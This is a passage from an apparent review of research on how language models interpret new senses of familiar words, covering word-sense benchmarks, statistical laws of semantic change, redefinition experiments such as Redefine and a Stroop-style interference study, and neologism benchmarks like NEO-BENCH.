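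The two sets of sentences differ in more than context. One came from real dialogue and debates and was labelled automatically, and the other came from a laboratory. Başar and colleagues also made a better comparison, testing the same sentences with and without context. The sentences came from recordings of mothers talking to small children, and the context was the mother's previous few utterances. Adding the context raised GPT-2's accuracy on *must* as a conclusion from 26% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy on *must* as an obligation from 80% to 69%. GPT-2's results for *may* did not fit the pattern. Without context, it got 60% of the permissions right and 27% of the possibilities. There were only 16 examples of each, so this could easily be chance, or the effect of a kind of speech that GPT-2 rarely saw in training.

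RoBERTa hardly showed the bias, probably because it reads the words on both sides of a word. *May have* usually expresses a possibility and *must be* a conclusion, but a left-to-right model computes its embedding of *may* before it reaches *have*. A model like GPT-2 can still use those later words when it processes the rest of the sentence, so its bias at *may* doesn't mean it misunderstands the whole sentence.

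The sense shares come from corpora other than the models' training data, and two grammatical words are a narrow basis for conclusions about nouns and verbs. Both senses of each word are also very common. Even the 16% of uses of *must* that express conclusions almost certainly gave Pythia a vast number of training examples to learn from. Its preference for the obligation sense therefore probably comes more from competition between the senses than from missing knowledge.

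### Choosing from a list of senses

The strongest models now handle established senses very well. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. Each model had to choose the word's sense from those listed in WordNet, given the sentence and usually the five sentences before it and the one after. For *fields* in a description of an English village church, the 17 options included enclosed farmland, a battlefield and an open plain.

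The best model, GPT-5.5, chose the correct sense 95.6% of the time. Always choosing the most frequent sense would have scored 61.6%, so a less frequent sense was correct on the other 38.4% of items. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors were on those items, it would have got about 88% of them right. This figure is slightly inflated because Philippov and colleagues had lexicographers recheck only the labels that versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. With the original labels, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8%, and the same calculation gives at least 79%.

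Smaller models did much worse. Phi 4 Mini scored 64.0%, not much better than a rule that ignores the context, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8%, worse than the rule.

The list normally put the most frequent sense first, which might have given the answer away. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses, the first one was correct 25.2% of the time, but the accuracy of five strong models fell by an average of only 0.23 points. The models chose the same sense on about 96% of items, wherever it was in the list.

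So a strong model with a paragraph of context does not simply fall back on the dominant sense. But that sense has only a mild advantage on this benchmark. If it is correct 62% of the time, the average odds in its favor are about 1.6 to 1, far below 999 to 1.

Choosing from a list is also easier than recognizing a sense that nobody has listed. Philippov and colleagues point out that their format separates the choice between senses from knowing which senses exist, and they treat their scores as an upper limit on what the models could do without the list. The list helps in several ways:

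- It tells the model that the word may have an unusual sense here. A reader of an ordinary sentence has to notice that the usual sense doesn't fit, which is hard if it fits fairly well.
- It describes each sense, so a model can compare the sentence with a definition and some examples even if it never learned the sense in training.
- It always contains the right answer, so a model can succeed by rejecting the alternatives.

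For a new sense, the list of senses may be missing or out of date. If a dictionary listed only senses of *ice* such as frozen water and frosting a cake, a model choosing among them for "Two pickups had iced the only charger" would have to pick a wrong one. To do better, it would have to reject the whole list and propose its own meaning. NewTerm's questions without definitions are closer to that task. Models scored 25 points higher there when given definitions, which fits the idea that much of the difficulty is in working out what the word could mean before choosing an answer. WordNet's senses are also well established, so models have had far more chance to learn them than a sense that appeared last year.

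### When the word and its context disagree

*Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model interprets a familiar word in a context that doesn't suit it. The experiments replace one word in a sentence with another. "The cat was purring loudly" might become "The chair was purring loudly", as if *chair* had gained the sense "cat". If the context determined the model's interpretation, the embedding of *chair* in the new sentence would be close to the embedding of *cat* in the original. If the established sense of *chair* determined it, the two embeddings would be far apart.

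Periti and colleagues replaced words in the input to BERT and two multilingual models of the same type, then measured the cosine distance between the two embeddings at every layer. They used synonyms to imitate an unchanged meaning, and random words of the same part of speech to imitate an unrelated new sense. They also tried opposites, and broader terms such as *animal* for *bird*. Because distances are not comparable between layers, they divided each one by the average distance for a separate set of random replacements at the same layer.

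For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, synonyms and opposites began at about 0.6 to 0.8 of the random distance and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the later layers. For verbs, they began at about 0.9 and ended between 0.6 and 0.7. The context therefore brought these replacements closer to the original word, though even a synonym stayed more than half as far away as a random word. For random replacements, the distance stayed about the same in all layers. Periti and colleagues conclude that the context had little or no effect on how the models represented a word with a completely new sense.

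That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Periti and colleagues divided the distances for random replacements by the distances for other random replacements, so the result would stay close to 1 even if the context drew both sets closer by the same amount. They report that their conclusions held with a different divisor, based on a special token outside the vocabulary, which removes some of the doubt. The experiment does show that the same context moves a word much further toward a related meaning than toward an unrelated one.

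Another of their experiments suggests that context does affect BERT's embeddings. They made an artificial corpus in which 46 words appeared in random new contexts to varying degrees, imitating words that had changed a little or a lot. The average embedding of each word tracked the amount of change well from the third layer onward. But when they grouped the embeddings into clusters, which should correspond to senses, the clusters did not reliably reveal the change. The embeddings had moved, but apparently not into a distinct region for the new sense. The model probably detects that the usage is unusual without arriving at a new meaning.

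These models are small and old, and nothing in the sentences explained the new sense. Periti and colleagues also tried Llama 2 7B, after training it to list words that could replace a marked word in a sentence. They compared its lists for texts from two periods to estimate how much each word had changed. The estimates correlated with human judgments at 0.731, against 0.450 for a similar method with BERT. Much of the difference could come from the extra training, and BERT also had to fill a gap without seeing the word. The human-judged changes were historical, so Llama 2 had probably met the newer senses many times. The result is therefore better evidence about recognizing known senses than about accepting unknown ones.

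### Why new senses gather on common words

New senses seem to arise more often in common words than in rare ones, which makes the competition between old and new senses matter more. This fits Zipf's second law, that frequent words have more senses. Zipf thought that high frequency caused people to extend a word to new but similar uses.

That correlation is ambiguous evidence because every new sense adds to a word's count. A word's frequency and its number of senses probably each increase the other to some extent.

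Kapatsinski, in *Lexical frequency and diffusion*, argues that frequency does come first in at least some cases. Common words come to mind more easily than rare ones, so a speaker may use a common word that is close enough in meaning even when a rarer word would fit better. Listeners can then adopt the new use. Kapatsinski calls this accessibility-driven extension.

In laboratory experiments, Harmon and Kapatsinski found that speakers often chose a frequent form over an infrequent one, even when they knew the infrequent one would be clearer to a listener. The preference disappeared when the experimenters made both forms equally easy to bring to mind. This is good evidence that speakers prefer the frequent form because it comes to mind more easily, at least in the laboratory, where new uses don't have to spread through a community.

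The theory predicts that when words compete for the same new use, the more common one is likely to gain it. If people name a spatial relation after a body part, for example, they are likely to choose a common word such as *back* over *shin*. The theory doesn't predict that the most common words in the language will gain the most senses, because a word that never comes to mind in the relevant situation won't be extended, however common it is.

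Unfortunately for language models, new senses tend to attach to common words, whose established senses dominate the training data. A new sense therefore starts with a tiny share of the word's uses. Some new senses eventually overtake the old one, as with body-part words that are now far more common as prepositions than in their original use, and the model's default then switches to the new sense. Until then, the new sense is rare even though the word is frequent. NewTerm made this combination even more likely by selecting its old words for high frequency.

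### Do common words change more slowly?

The best-known statistical work on changing word meanings seems to contradict all this. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, measured how fast meanings changed in six collections of historical text in English, French, German and Chinese. They computed one embedding per word for each decade and took the cosine distance between one decade and the next as the word's rate of change. The rates followed a formula of the type

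$$\Delta(w) \propto f(w)^{\beta_f} \times d(w)^{\beta_d}$$

where $f$ is the word's frequency and $d$ measures how varied its contexts are, as a stand-in for its number of senses. The exponent $\beta_f$ was between −1.24 and −0.30, so common words changed more slowly. Hamilton and colleagues named this the law of conformity. The exponent $\beta_d$ was between 0.08 and 0.53, so among words of the same frequency, those with more senses changed faster. They named this the law of innovation.

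They offered two possible reasons for the law of conformity. People may misuse rare words more often, so that their meanings drift. Or people may resist new uses of common words because they know what everyone else means by them.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the method would still find the laws when word meanings could not change from one decade to the next. They shuffled twentieth-century English fiction between decades, so that each "decade" contained a mixture of all of them. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

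The cause is sampling noise. Even if a word's meaning is perfectly stable, two samples of text will contain slightly different neighbors for it, and the two embeddings will differ. For two independent samples $x$ and $y$ of the same word, scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, which is twice the cosine distance. Its average value is also twice the total variance of the embedding's coordinates. Therefore

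$$E[\text{cosine distance}] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

When a word occurs more often, the variance and the apparent change both shrink. Variance is usually inversely proportional to sample size, so noise alone can make the apparent change follow an inverse power of frequency, the kind of formula that Hamilton and colleagues found.

The critique has limits. Hamilton and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and used a method called SGNS, which starts each decade's embeddings from those of the previous decade. Dubossarsky and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a different kind of embedding, though they report similar results with SGNS. They also found that frequency explained more of the variation in measured change in the real corpus (67%) than in the shuffled control (56%). They conclude that frequency probably slows change, but much less than Hamilton and colleagues claimed. The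 critique also weakened the law of innovation, because the measure of varied contexts was closely tied to frequency.

Later work has not settled the question. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, a 2018 survey, described the existence of such laws as an open question. Kapatsinski reports that Uban, Ciobanu and Dinu (2021) added the kind of controls Dubossarsky and colleagues had recommended and found that frequent words changed more. Kawasaki and colleagues (2022) compared related words in the Romance languages and found signs that frequent words changed less. Two studies of databases of known meaning changes also reached different conclusions about how much frequency matters compared with how concrete a word is.

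Which texts a word is common in may also matter. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared embeddings from general tweets with embeddings from tweets about the pandemic, for the 1,000 most frequent words. Words that were common on Twitter before the pandemic were more stable, while those common in the pandemic tweets were less stable. The second finding may partly reflect the change of topic, since a word used mostly about the virus will have different neighbors even if its meaning is the same.

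The measurements on both sides of this dispute do not bear directly on new senses, because an embedding for a whole decade averages over all of a word's uses. Montanelli and Periti (2023), in *A Survey on Contextualised Semantic Shift Detection*, point out that this average mostly reflects the dominant sense, which supplies most of the occurrences. Their example is *rock*, whose musical sense grew to include a way of life while the sense "stone" stayed the same.

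Suppose that *ice* gains the charging sense with a share of 0.2%. If the two senses have distinct embeddings, the word's average embedding moves only 0.2% of the way toward the new one, far too little to distinguish from noise. A study that tracks this average would record *ice* as stable. So common words could keep their dominant senses for centuries, in line with the law of conformity, and still gain new minor senses faster than rare words do. This combination would be the hardest for a language model, because the number of rare senses would grow while the dominant sense stayed dominant.

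## Experiments that give familiar words new meanings

Researchers can test whether a word's established sense competes with a new one by stating the new meaning in the prompt. A prompt saying that *doctor* means *forest* gives the model all the information it needs, so if the model still favors *hospital*, the familiar sense must be interfering.

### Redefining π

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions about symbols and words with changed meanings. One question begins "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. The tester doesn't have the model write an answer, but counts whichever of the two it gives the higher probability as its choice.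 With two answers, guessing would be right half the time.

In every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model scored lower than the smallest, though the scores did not fall steadily. The smallest models all scored above 50%, but more than half of the series fell to 50% or lower at their largest size, including PaLM and Chinchilla, the two largest models. People found the task easy, and their answers matched the intended ones on every question in a random sample.

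McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models have a stronger prior, meaning that they rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. That is plausible, but the small models may have preferred the right answer without understanding the instruction, because weak models tend to repeat what they have just read and 462 starts with a 4. The contest also selected tasks because they showed a decline, so Redefine is not evidence of how often larger models do worse at following definitions.

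The programming language Python lets a program swap two of its built-in functions, so that `len` prints its input and `print` returns a length. After the swap, a function that should print the length of `x` has to contain `len(print(x))`. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found that large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`, which is wrong after the swap.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave 19 models new values for physical and mathematical constants and for units of measurement. They counted an answer as anchored if the model answered the question correctly before the redefinition and incorrectly after it. In one test, they gave 15 constants unrealistic values, such as −10 for π, and asked for little more than the first digit. Neither the smallest nor the largest Llama 3 model gave any anchored answers when responding in its own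 words. In another test, they swapped the values of constants of very different sizes and asked harder questions. The Llama with 405 billion parameters gave 8 anchored answers out of 15 (53%), and the one with 8 billion gave 3 (20%).

Part of that gap comes from the definition of an anchored answer. A model can be anchored only on questions it could answer without the redefinition, and larger models can answer more of the hard ones. There is also good reason to ignore the redefinition in some of the hard questions. One redefines π as −10 and then asks for the Earth's surface area without mentioning π again, but the area would be negative under that definition. Another redefines the square root of 2 as −2 and asks for the diagonal of a square. A person might well give the real answer to both.

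The 2023 conclusion that larger models do worse on Redefine doesn't describe today's strongest models. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran the same 1,244 questions on three recent models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning on about 98%, so they were following the instruction rather than recalling learned answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%, so at least one current model still has the problem.

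### A Stroop test for words

A model can give the right answer and still be biased toward the wrong one. Wang (2026) measured this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a method based on the Stroop task, a 1935 psychological test in which people name the ink color of a printed word. They are slower when the word names a different color.

In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines *doctor* as *forest*, and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to *doctor*, using only the glossary. The right answer, which Wang calls the target, is *forest*. The familiar answer, or distractor, is *hospital*. The neutral version of the prompt replaces *doctor* both times with a word that has weak associations, such as *class*, and is otherwise identical. Because both versions have the same target and distractor, any difference in results between the versions must come from the redefined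 word.

Wang scored each prompt by how much the model preferred the target $t$ to the distractor $d$, and defined interference as the drop in that preference:

$$S = \log P(t) - \log P(d), \qquad \Delta = S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$$

The neutral score is an average over about six neutral words. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.4 bits), and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

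In the *doctor* example, a small Gemma model had a neutral score of 16.64 and a conflict score of 8.03, so the interference was 8.61 nats. The odds in favor of *forest* fell from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. The model would still answer *forest* practically every time, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the interference. The odds are so high partly because the model only has to copy *forest* from the prompt.

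There were 176 items, each in four kinds of prompt, such as the rules of a game or a technical document. Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and all showed interference on average. It ranged from 1.31 nats for the larger instruction-trained Gemma to 2.71 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which divides the odds in favor of the target by about 4 and 15, respectively. In a statistical model that also controlled for the kind of item and prompt, larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed less interference. This agrees better with the recent Redefine scores than with the 2023 ones.

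The items came in four families. To measure the strength of the familiar association, Wang also asked each model for a word related to *doctor* with no definition in the prompt, and recorded how much higher the log probability was for *hospital* than for *forest*. The last column of the table shows how much interference rose for each extra nat of that difference.

| New meaning | Example | Mean interference (nats) | Prompts with interference | Rise per nat of familiar preference |
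|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | *small* means *big* | 1.16 | 70% | 0.03 |
| Unrelated | *doctor* means *forest* | 3.97 | 92% | 0.20 |
| Another known sense or entity | *jaguar* means *car* | 2.66 | 86% | 0.15 |
| Technical sense | *thread* means *process* | 2.54 | 84% | 0.19 |

Interference grew with the strength of the familiar association in three of the four families, but for opposites the slope was too small to distinguish from zero. Wang notes that the prompts for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it, so the wording could be responsible. Opposites also differ from the other families because the old meaning partly supports the new answer. *Small* and *big* occur in much the same contexts, so a model that reads *small* already tends to predict *big*.

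The interference was largest for unrelated meanings and smaller for *jaguar* and *thread*, whose new meanings are real ones that presumably appeared in the models' training data. This fits the idea that a known minor sense is easier to bring out than a completely new one. However, the families use different words, and each family except the opposites has only 30 to 36 items.

If a model combined the evidence from the definition with its prior odds by multiplying them, like the ideal reader in the odds calculation, each extra nat of preference for *hospital* would add a full nat of interference. The measured slopes in the three families are a fifth of that or less, so the definition seems to remove most, but not all, of the familiar association's influence. This comparison is rough, because part of a model's preference for *hospital* over *forest* may have nothing to do with *doctor*, and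 that part would lower the neutral score as well.

Wang argues that a definition settles what a word means in a document, so a model should not weigh it against its prior as it would evidence, which can be mistaken. In Wang's view, a model that mixes the two lets the old meaning keep competing with the new one. Kim and colleagues suspected similar competition in KoAGE, where definitions helped models analyze newer words more than older ones, but they could not measure it directly.

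### Copying activations between runs

Wang then used activation patching to look for where in the model the new meaning loses influence. In this method, the researcher runs the model on the neutral prompt and saves its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The researcher then runs the same model on the conflict prompt and replaces some of its activations with the saved ones. If this restores the model's preference for the target, the saved activations contain information that the conflict run lacked.

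Wang measured the result with

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

where $M$ is the model's preference for the target over the distractor at the last position of the prompt. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the neutral preference completely. The experiment used five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and only the opposites, such as *small means big*.

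The positions that mattered were the word being defined (*small*), its new meaning in the definition (*big*), and the later use of *small* in the question. Patching all three restored 0.92 to 1.06 of the lost preference, depending on the model. The best pair was always the two occurrences of *small*, which restored 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layer. This is not very surprising, because *small* is the only word that differs between the prompts, and patching it early in the network is almost the same as replacing it with the neutral word. The result for *big* is more interesting, because it is the same token in both prompts but its activation differed depending on which word it was defining. Also restoring it added 0.11 to 0.36.

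When Wang took the activation for *big* from a different item and kept the other two patches, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and on average the model ended up further from the right answer than with no patch at all. Wang traced this to the two answers' logits, which are their scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The mismatched patch lowered the familiar answer's logit at least as much as the correct patch did, but it lowered the new meaning's logit far more. The model therefore had to keep a strong representation of the new sense as well as weaken the old one.

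Wang acknowledges that an activation from another item usually represents a different word, such as *cold* instead of *big*, so it would damage the right answer even if the link between *small* and its new meaning played no part. A fairer test would use an activation from another item with the same target. Opposites were the only family in which stronger associations did not cause more interference, so the patching can't explain why they did in the other families.

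### How one sentence can undo a redefinition

Wang's prompts contain only the definition and the question. In a real text, other sentences follow, and some of them will use the word in its old sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this situation in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They paired each of 30 words with every other one in both directions, which gives 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, to interpret one word as if it were the other.

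In their example, the model had to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray ___", first with no instruction and then after an instruction to interpret *letter* as *mouse*. Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction lowered the probability of the ordinary word (here *mouse*) from 18% to 2%, while the probability of the redefined word (*letter*) rose from 0% to 59%. The ordinary word started at only 18% because many other words fit such sentences.

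The model seemed to have learned the new meaning, but its behavior went beyond the instruction, which was about interpreting *letter* and did not ask the model to write it. A reader could follow the instruction perfectly and still call the animal a mouse. One of the alternative instructions, tested on 56 pairs, told the model not to change how it produced the words, yet Goworek and Dubossarsky report the same general pattern for all the versions. They accept that their measure can't separate a change in how the model understands a word from a change in which word it prefers to write.

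They then put one more sentence between the instruction and the test. The table shows the results for the case where *letter* should mean *mouse*, with shortened example sentences.

| Sentence in between | Meaning it implies | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | *letter* means "mouse" | Almost none |
| The mouse eats crumbs | *mouse* still means "mouse" | Reversed, so the model prefers *mouse* again |
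| She mailed the mouse | *mouse* means "letter" | Reversed |
| She mailed the letter | *letter* still means "letter" | Weaker, but not reversed |

Nothing in the prompt connected the extra sentence with the instruction, yet an ordinary sentence about a mouse was enough to cancel the instruction. The same sentences had almost no effect when there was no instruction. "The letter eats crumbs" on its own did not make the model call a mouse a letter, and it raised the probability of *mouse* by about five points. The model did not learn a new sense from a single odd use, but few people would either.

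When a word gains a new sense in real use, two kinds of ordinary sentence can make that sense harder to learn. Some still use the word in its old sense, such as *doctor* for physicians in the last row of the table. Others express the new meaning with existing words, such as *maim* and *wound* for injuries in the second row. The experiment suggests that the second kind interferes more, because it shows that the meaning already has a name. But the experiment covers one model of moderate size and 30 words. Many of the pairs also cross parts of speech, such as *truth* and *run*, which makes some of the odd sentences ungrammatical as well as strange.

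### Familiar words without their definitions

Contracts and manuals often redefine ordinary words, usually in one place, and a model may see only a later passage. One contract that Wu and Xiao used restricts *Trademarks* to a list of names in an appendix. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks, with no hint that the word has a narrow meaning. GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered a question about whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, but answered correctly once it saw the definition.

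For a controlled test, Wu and Xiao made up the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their usual meanings. They then asked multiple-choice questions that depended on the meanings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on 456 questions when the model did not see the definitions.

| Model | Common word, new meaning | Invented word | Common word, usual meaning |
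|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 | 25.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-6-astra | 36.5 | 12.7 | 4.2 |

The redefined common words caused nearly twice as many errors as the invented words in DeepSeek's model and almost three times as many in OpenAI's. The models had never seen the invented words, so rarity alone doesn't explain the errors. A model has to rely on context to interpret an invented word, but it may assume a familiar word has its usual meaning and overlook the context.

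The errors on redefined familiar words were also harder to catch. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer each question once and then ten more times with some randomness. Among the questions it first got wrong, the most common of the ten answers was still wrong for 65% of those with redefined words, 58% of those with invented words, and 43% of those with words in their usual meaning. Wu and Xiao also checked whether the model's stated confidence was lower when it was wrong. The area under the curve (here the probability that a wrong answer came with lower confidence than a right one) was 0.72 for invented words and 0.46 for redefined common words, where 0.5 is chance. Low confidence therefore helped identify errors on invented words but not on redefined ones.

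Giving the models a short explanation of the term, drafted from the source, reduced the overall error rate on the 456 questions from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6-astra. Part of this gain may come from matching words, because the correct option often shared the most words with the explanation. On 180 questions without an obvious clue of this kind, taken from a larger set, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition still raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%.

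Asking the model to supply its own definition did not help. On the larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's own explanations corrected 86 answers and spoiled 79, as one would expect if they described the established senses. Having a model explain the terms first is a common way to improve answers, but it probably does little for a word whose local meaning the model doesn't know.

Models wrote the questions, and nobody has checked most of the answers. Wu and Xiao's two checker models both confirmed 18 of 20 sampled answers on the made-up vocabulary, but only 13 of 20 on the contracts. On the contracts, adding the definitions corrected about half of GPT-5.6-terra's errors, and faulty questions may account for some of the rest.

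### New senses that follow a pattern

The redefinitions so far have been arbitrary or made up for a test. Most real new senses are related to the old one, and they often follow a pattern that other words share, which linguists call regular polysemy. English speakers call the supports of a table its *legs* and one end of a bed its *head*, so a new use of a body-part word for part of an object isn't completely surprising. The celebrity sense of *star* is irregular, because other words for celestial objects have not gained it.

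Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025), in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, tested whether models find new senses more acceptable when they follow such a pattern. They used 190 English sentences that psychologists had written for an experiment with people. There were three kinds:

- 40 sentences used a word in an established sense, such as the *tongue* of a shoe.
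- 70 gave a word a sense it does not have but which follows one of seven existing patterns, as in "We can see the knee of the chair getting damaged."
- 80 used a pattern that does not exist in English, as in "My brother painted the curry of the controller in blue."

People had rated each sentence from 0 ("no sense at all") to 100 ("completely acceptable"). Temerko and colleagues compared these ratings with the surprisal of the key word. If models handle new senses as people do, key words in lower-rated sentences should have higher surprisal, which gives a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.78 for the larger RoBERTa, −0.68 for the larger BERT and −0.65 for two Llama 3 models. BERT and RoBERTa probably did better because they could use the words on both sides of the key word, as the human readers could. The cosine similarity between a word and its sentence correlated positively with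 the ratings in some cases and negatively in others.

Surprisal also separated the three kinds of sentence, as the human ratings did. When Temerko and colleagues sorted the new senses by how regular their pattern was, people distinguished low, medium and high regularity. RoBERTa and Llama distinguished low from the other two but not medium from high. For both people and models, the number of words that follow a pattern mattered less than the share of words with the first sense that also have the second.

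These results are encouraging for models, but the main correlation covers all 190 sentences, so some of it comes from telling established senses from nonsense, which requires no understanding of new senses. A model could also predict *knee* after "the" in a sentence about a chair without being able to identify which part of the chair it refers to. A similar test on 42 French sentences found no significant correlation for individual words, probably because the sample was so small.

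People also experience interference when a familiar word changes its meaning. The Stroop effect shows that they can't switch off a word's usual meaning, and Wang points to older psychological experiments in which people changed their beliefs less than the evidence warranted. A new meaning seems easier to accept when it fits a known pattern. According to Temerko and colleagues, Zhu (2021) found that preschool children quickly grasp regular extensions of a word's meaning with little exposure, and Brocher and colleagues found that adults need extra effort to choose between a word's unrelated meanings. People answered all the sampled Redefine questions as intended, but they had no time limit and nobody measured whether they hesitated. So people probably share the lingering influence of the usual meaning that Wang found, but not the outright errors of the 2023 models.

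### Association strength is not word frequency

Wang's experiment shows that strong associations make a word harder to redefine, but this doesn't mean that common words are harder to redefine than rare ones. *Kumquat* is rare but has strong associations, since almost everything written about it concerns fruit. *Class*, *point*, *type* and *thing* are all very common, but they were among Wang's neutral words, which were chosen as the baseline because they bring little to mind.

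Wang's statistical model included the difference in frequency between the two possible answers, such as *forest* and *hospital*, but not the frequency of *doctor*. Temerko and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a word's frequency and its surprisal in a new sense (−0.21 for RoBERTa and −0.27 for Llama 3.1), with common words slightly less surprising. Wu and Xiao used how common a term was to predict which questions models would get wrong, and their predictions were little better than chance.

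Frequency could still matter, because a common word has had more chances to acquire strong associations, mostly with its dominant sense. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would need to redefine words that differ in frequency but have equally strong associations, which none of these experiments did.

A sense defined in a prompt also differs from one that has spread through a community. Speakers use a shared sense in characteristic contexts, and a model trained on their writing can learn those contexts, which may make the sense easier to recognize than *doctor* meaning *forest*. On the other hand, GPT-6-astra follows a stated redefinition almost every time, and a hunting story that uses *doctor* for a fatal wound usually doesn't include one.

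## New words and new senses compared on the same benchmarks

The redefinition experiments show that an old sense can interfere with a new one, but the experimenters invented most of the new meanings. If models also fail in different ways on real new words and new senses, a benchmark containing both should show it. Few benchmarks contain both. Lee and colleagues, for example, left semantic neologisms out of KoNeoBench because it is hard to establish when a new sense first appeared. NEO-BENCH and a larger Chinese benchmark from 2026 include both types, but their results differ on which is harder.

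### Old words in NEO-BENCH

Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 English terms that became popular around 2020 to 2023. They sorted them into 1,092 lexical neologisms (terms for new concepts, such as *long covid*), 1,196 morphological ones (blends such as *doomscrolling*) and 217 semantic ones (existing words with new senses).

Llama's tokenizer split lexical neologisms into pieces averaging 2.36 characters, compared with 2.98 for morphological neologisms and 3.24 for semantic ones. A model therefore has to reconstruct many lexical neologisms from very small fragments, while most old words come in larger, familiar pieces.

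Semantic neologisms also ranked best by perplexity. Among some 5,000 words, the average neologism ranked 463rd and the average familiar alternative 45th. Semantic neologisms ranked 266 places better than the other types, and lexical neologisms ranked 226 places worse.

The definitions gave nearly the opposite order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 322 lexical, 341 morphological and 87 semantic neologisms. Random guessing would score about 17% on the cloze test, which had six options.

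| Model | Cloze: lexical | Cloze: morphological | Cloze: semantic | Definition: lexical | Definition: morphological | Definition: semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.0 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.6 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 62.8 | 49.4 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 60.5 | 48.0 | 55.1 | 80.4 | 58.1 | 47.1 |

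In every row, the model defined semantic neologisms less accurately than lexical ones. Zheng and colleagues report that models defined semantic neologisms least accurately overall because they gave the word's most common meaning instead of the new one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B did slightly better on semantic neologisms than on morphological ones, but with only 87 items, a score near 50% could be off by about ten points either way.

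The cloze scores overstate how well the models know new senses. A model that was never trained on the charging sense of *ice* can still choose *ice* to fill a gap, because it is a familiar word that may suit the topic. New forms lack this advantage. In 28% of the passages, on average, the models chose the familiar distractor instead of the neologism that the original writer had used.

In two model families, training to follow instructions improved definitions of lexical neologisms but not of semantic ones. OLMo's score on lexical neologisms rose from 67.4% to 80.4% and Mistral's from 66.1% to 76.7%. On semantic neologisms, OLMo fell from 52.9% to 47.1% and Mistral from 49.4% to 47.1%. Those drops are too small to mean much, and other models did not follow the pattern. Llama 2 7B's lexical score hardly changed (58.7% before, 58.1% after), and Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of the first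 Llama, did better than the original on semantic neologisms too (41.4% against 34.5%).

New words and new senses also produced different kinds of error. GPT-4 answered that *falstalgia*, misguided nostalgia for a past that wasn't very good, might be a typo for *nostalgia*. GPT-3.5 answered that it could find no information on *flurona*, a simultaneous infection with influenza and COVID-19. Of the 750 terms, GPT-3.5 declined to define 96 and defined 95 wrongly. A familiar word with a new sense, such as *ice*, lacks the unfamiliar spelling that might lead a model to decline. That fits Wu and Xiao's finding that low confidence helped identify errors on invented words but not on redefined common ones.

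Literal translation is a similar error. Five leading systems correctly translated only 34% to 47% of 100 sentences containing neologisms into Chinese, but 67% to 73% after Zheng and colleagues replaced the neologism with a familiar word. Human raters found the fewest good translations among the semantic neologisms. BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, did not show the same pattern. On a larger set of sentences, GPT-4's BLEU score was 0.491 for semantic neologisms, 0.466 for lexical ones and 0.414 for morphological ones. A literal translation of an old word can share much of its wording with the right one, so BLEU can give it a high score even when it is wrong.

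### How much of surprisal is frequency

Frequency alone could account for much of the good perplexity ranking of semantic neologisms. In a model that used only word frequencies, a word a thousand times rarer than another would have about ten more bits of surprisal, enough to raise the perplexity of a 60-token passage by about 12%. Other things being equal, a passage with a common word would therefore have lower perplexity than one with a rare word, whatever either word means.

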